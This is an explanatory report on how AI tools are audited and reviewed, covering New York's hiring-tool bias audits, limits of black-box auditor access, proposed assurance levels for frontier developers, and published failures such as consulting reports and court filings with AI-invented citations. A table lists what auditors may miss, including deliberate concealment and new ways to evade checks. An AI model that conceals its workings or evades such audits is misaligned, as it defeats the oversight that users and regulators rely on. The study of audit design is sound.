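The published results looked good, since only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But employers have a reason to withhold bad results, which a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination case. The maximum penalty for not publishing, which the researchers estimate at about $550,000 a year, may be smaller than the cost of losing such a case. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people about the audits. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then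 declined to publish it. Some thought many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8.

Selective publication could account for the difference. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 25 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only two of the 50 with bad results do, 93% of the published audits will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher. Nobody can work out the share among all audited tools from the published audits alone.

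By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits. The city keeps no central register, so researchers have to search for the reports to count them.

### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the hotline never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

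The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including some with the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had seldom used its own investigation procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

Neither review could have found an employer that should have published an audit and did not, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published one.

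The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to review audits more thoroughly. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all of the potential problems the Comptroller had found. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know an employer used it.

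Enforcement may have improved since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff, though it is referring to the department's work in general, not to hiring tools in particular. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Access to the system

Auditors of hiring tools often lack the access they need. Employers usually rent these tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can normally examine the supplier's training data or the model's inner workings.

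In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model and reading its answers is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who can also examine the model's internal workings can search for failures more efficiently and study their causes. Training data, documentation and the developer's own test results can show them where to look. For example, an auditor who knows that the training data included the test questions will trust a high score less.

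Auditors who rely on querying a model can also miss faults in how a company runs it. When Anthropic's systems began misdirecting 0.8% of requests for one model in August 2025, an auditor who sent 100 queries would have had a 45% chance of never encountering the fault, assuming it affected requests at random. Even an auditor who received a bad answer might have taken it for an ordinary mistake, whereas server records would have shown where each request went.

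The kind of access an auditor most needs depends on the claim. To attest the summarising tool's error rate, an auditor needs a random sample of real summaries and their source documents far more than the model's internal numbers. The auditor must also draw the sample or verify how the operator drew it, because an operator can make almost any tool look good by supplying 300 hand-picked summaries.

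### Independence and proposed levels of assurance

The audited organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Local Law 144 requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. For the most demanding audits, they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

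They also propose four levels of assurance for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it, and the cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with and without some safeguards; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
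| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of training and test records; past incidents; staff across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; sites, at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

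Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately and that level 4 might be possible in late 2027 at the earliest. A level 1 auditor accepts much of what the company says without verifying it, and some professions would not call the result an audit.

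The levels cover dangers such as cyberattacks and stolen models as well as unreliable output, so they are a poor fit for an operator with a single summarising tool. That operator has less reason to pay for protection against elaborate deception than for an auditor who draws the sample independently, checks the labels and returns when the tool changes. A higher level would not make the tool more accurate or determine whether a 2% error rate is acceptable.

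## What do published failures show about professional review?

Few organisations publish audits of their AI tools, so much of the public evidence about professional review comes from mistakes that outsiders found in finished documents. Each case shows that a review failed, often on an error that anyone could have found in minutes, but not how often review works, because nobody publishes the errors that reviewers catch.

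Several of the best-known cases involve large accounting firms. The documents were consulting reports and marketing papers, not audit opinions, so they don't show how well these firms audit accounts.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system it uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. With the client's consent, staff used a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, they also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the report's citations.

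Deloitte delivered the final report on 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the client a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed. According to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist. The report gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney, and the journalist alleged that it had misused the article. The report cited it to justify a principle of software design, but the article argued against overly strict welfare conditions.

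Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had caused citation errors, and later corrected errors in the court summary. Newsday (2025) reported that the original version also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

At least one review inside Deloitte should have covered the errors. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking AI output against its sources. According to the September letter, staff reviewed the output and "corrected some errors" but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The client had little time to find the errors. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show a proposed timetable in which the department would send its comments by 2 July and Deloitte would deal with them the next day.

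Deloitte wrote that it had told its client the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had apologised immediately but never mentioned AI, and demanded the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid it, about 22% of the contract.

Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer then directed a full review of the report. The firm corrected the citations and the court summary, and stated that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that another version replaced this corrected version in February 2026 "to address identified corrections". It doesn't specify the corrections, so it is unclear whether the second review had missed errors of the same kind.

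### Newfoundland and Western Australia

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The report had cost nearly C$1.6 million. That November *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited papers that did not exist and attributed them to real researchers. One of these researchers, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six people listed as her co-authors.

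*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) includes Deloitte Canada's reply. The firm said that it had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct these and stood by its recommendations. That defence is harder to accept if *The Independent* is right that the report used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Deloitte did not explain how anyone had reviewed the citations. An official investigation seems unlikely, since *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that a watchdog says it cannot conduct one. Internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped to write the government's response to the original story.

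Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of the costs and benefits of merging three universities in Perth. Deloitte disclosed in the study that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that in October 2026 a Reddit post drew attention to invented references in the study. Deloitte called the references minor errors, and the government told Deloitte to correct the study.

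*Guardian Australia* then checked the sums in the appendix. Two costs for one possible merger added up to A$659 million, but the study gave the total as A$399 million. Nobody has established whether AI made this mistake. The state wrote to Deloitte to speed up a refund, but said it had been told that the errors did not affect the study's modelling or findings. The head of one of the universities ridiculed the study, and Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reported complaints about its assumptions.

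Deloitte may still have learned from the federal case. The study is dated 2025, so staff may have written it before the firm changed anything.

### KPMG and PwC

The papers from KPMG and PwC promoted the firms' own expertise, so no client was waiting to check them. In *A report on the benefits of AI* (June 2026), Moon wrote that an investigation had found many hallucinations in a 2025 KPMG paper on that subject.

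Two months later GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, accused PwC Middle East of publishing at least four papers with invented citations or claims between 2024 and 2026. PwC told the *Financial Times* that it had quality control processes for research and expected all its people to follow them. In that reply, PwC neither admitted the errors nor explained how they passed those processes. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* adds that GPTZero has made similar findings about Deloitte, EY and KPMG.

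GPTZero benefits commercially from such stories, and its judgement that a machine wrote a passage is hard to verify. But its claim that a cited article does not exist is much easier to test, because anyone can search for the article. GPTZero also left out faulty references that it could not confidently attribute to AI.

### A drug maker that relied on an AI agent

Drug manufacturers in the United States must have a quality unit, which approves procedures and checks production records before the company releases a product. The FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, in October 2025. The agency's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), states that the company used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records, and failed to review those documents properly.

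Purolea had also sold its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it did not know about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. To notice this omission, a reviewer would have had to check the AI's documents for each requirement in the regulations.

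AI was only part of the trouble at Purolea. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had not tested finished products for harmful microbes. A company that neglected such basic duties might have had poor procedures even without AI.

Purolea stopped making drugs, but some of its unexpired products were still on sale. In its warning letter, the FDA left the company free to use AI if it resumed production, but required an authorised person in the quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produced. The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

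### Errors that were cheap to check

A non-expert could have found many of these errors. The table includes the journalist's allegation about Carney's article, which Deloitte did not specifically address in its letters.

| Error | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Books by Crawford that do not exist | Search a library catalogue |
| Wrong title for Carney's article | Look up the journal issue |
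| A$659 million given as A$399 million | Add two numbers |
| Carney's article allegedly misused | Read the article |
| No process validation at Purolea | Compare the procedures with the regulations |

At two minutes each, a person could look up 200 references in under seven hours, a small cost on a A$440,000 contract. Deloitte could have checked the federal report's citations for even less. Staff had given the AI tool a complete list of sources along with the draft citations, so ordinary software could have flagged any source in the finished citations that was not on the list.

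The quick checks are also the ones outsiders can do. Crawford could tell at once that she had not written the book attributed to her, whereas showing that a consultant chose a poor assumption or ignored an important study may take weeks and still be open to dispute. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent invented references relative to subtle errors. They also come mostly from public documents, since the supposed author of an invented book will never see it cited in a consultant's confidential report to a company.

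### Court filings

In court, an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had persisted instead of correcting the error.

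Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, uses this database to collect decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is a poor measure of how well lawyers check their work.

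The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but recent figures are likely to rise as he finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases. Even a complete count would not give an error rate without the number of AI-assisted filings that contain no errors.

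### Invented references in medical journals

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used an automated system to search nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, published between January 2023 and February 2026, for references to articles that do not exist. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, or about one paper in 880. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

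Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Most of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fake.

The true rate could well be higher. The researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were fake, but not how many fakes their system missed. They also checked only the 97.1 million references that had an identifier from PubMed, an index of medical research, and left out about 28 million others. Fakes may be more common among those, because an invented article has no identifier of its own.

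The audit could not determine what caused the fakes. Some were already getting through in 2023, and the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. But Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale.

### The errors that reviewers caught

A rate among published papers still does not show how well journals review them. It depends on how many manuscripts with invented references reach the journals as well as on how many of those the reviewers miss:

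share of published papers affected ≈ share of submitted papers affected × share of those that review misses

The figure of one in 277 is consistent with one manuscript in 250 having an invented reference and review missing 90% of those manuscripts, or with one in 28 having one and review missing only 10%. Both cases assume that journals otherwise accept affected and unaffected papers at the same rate. The tenfold rise since 2023 could mean that authors submit more invented references, that reviewers catch fewer, or both.

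For the consulting firms, even the share of published reports with errors is unknown. A firm with three public failures might have issued 30 AI-assisted reports or 3,000. The federal case shows only that a policy of checking AI output against its sources, with training for the whole team, did not ensure that anyone checked every source. A client who wants to know how a firm prevents invented references should therefore ask for evidence of the checks as well as a copy of the policy.

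Firms could learn much more about their reviews from their own records. Deloitte's first review of the federal report corrected some errors and its later review found others, but its letters don't give either count. If the first had corrected 30 and the second had found 20 more, the first would have caught at most 60% of the errors, since both could have missed some.
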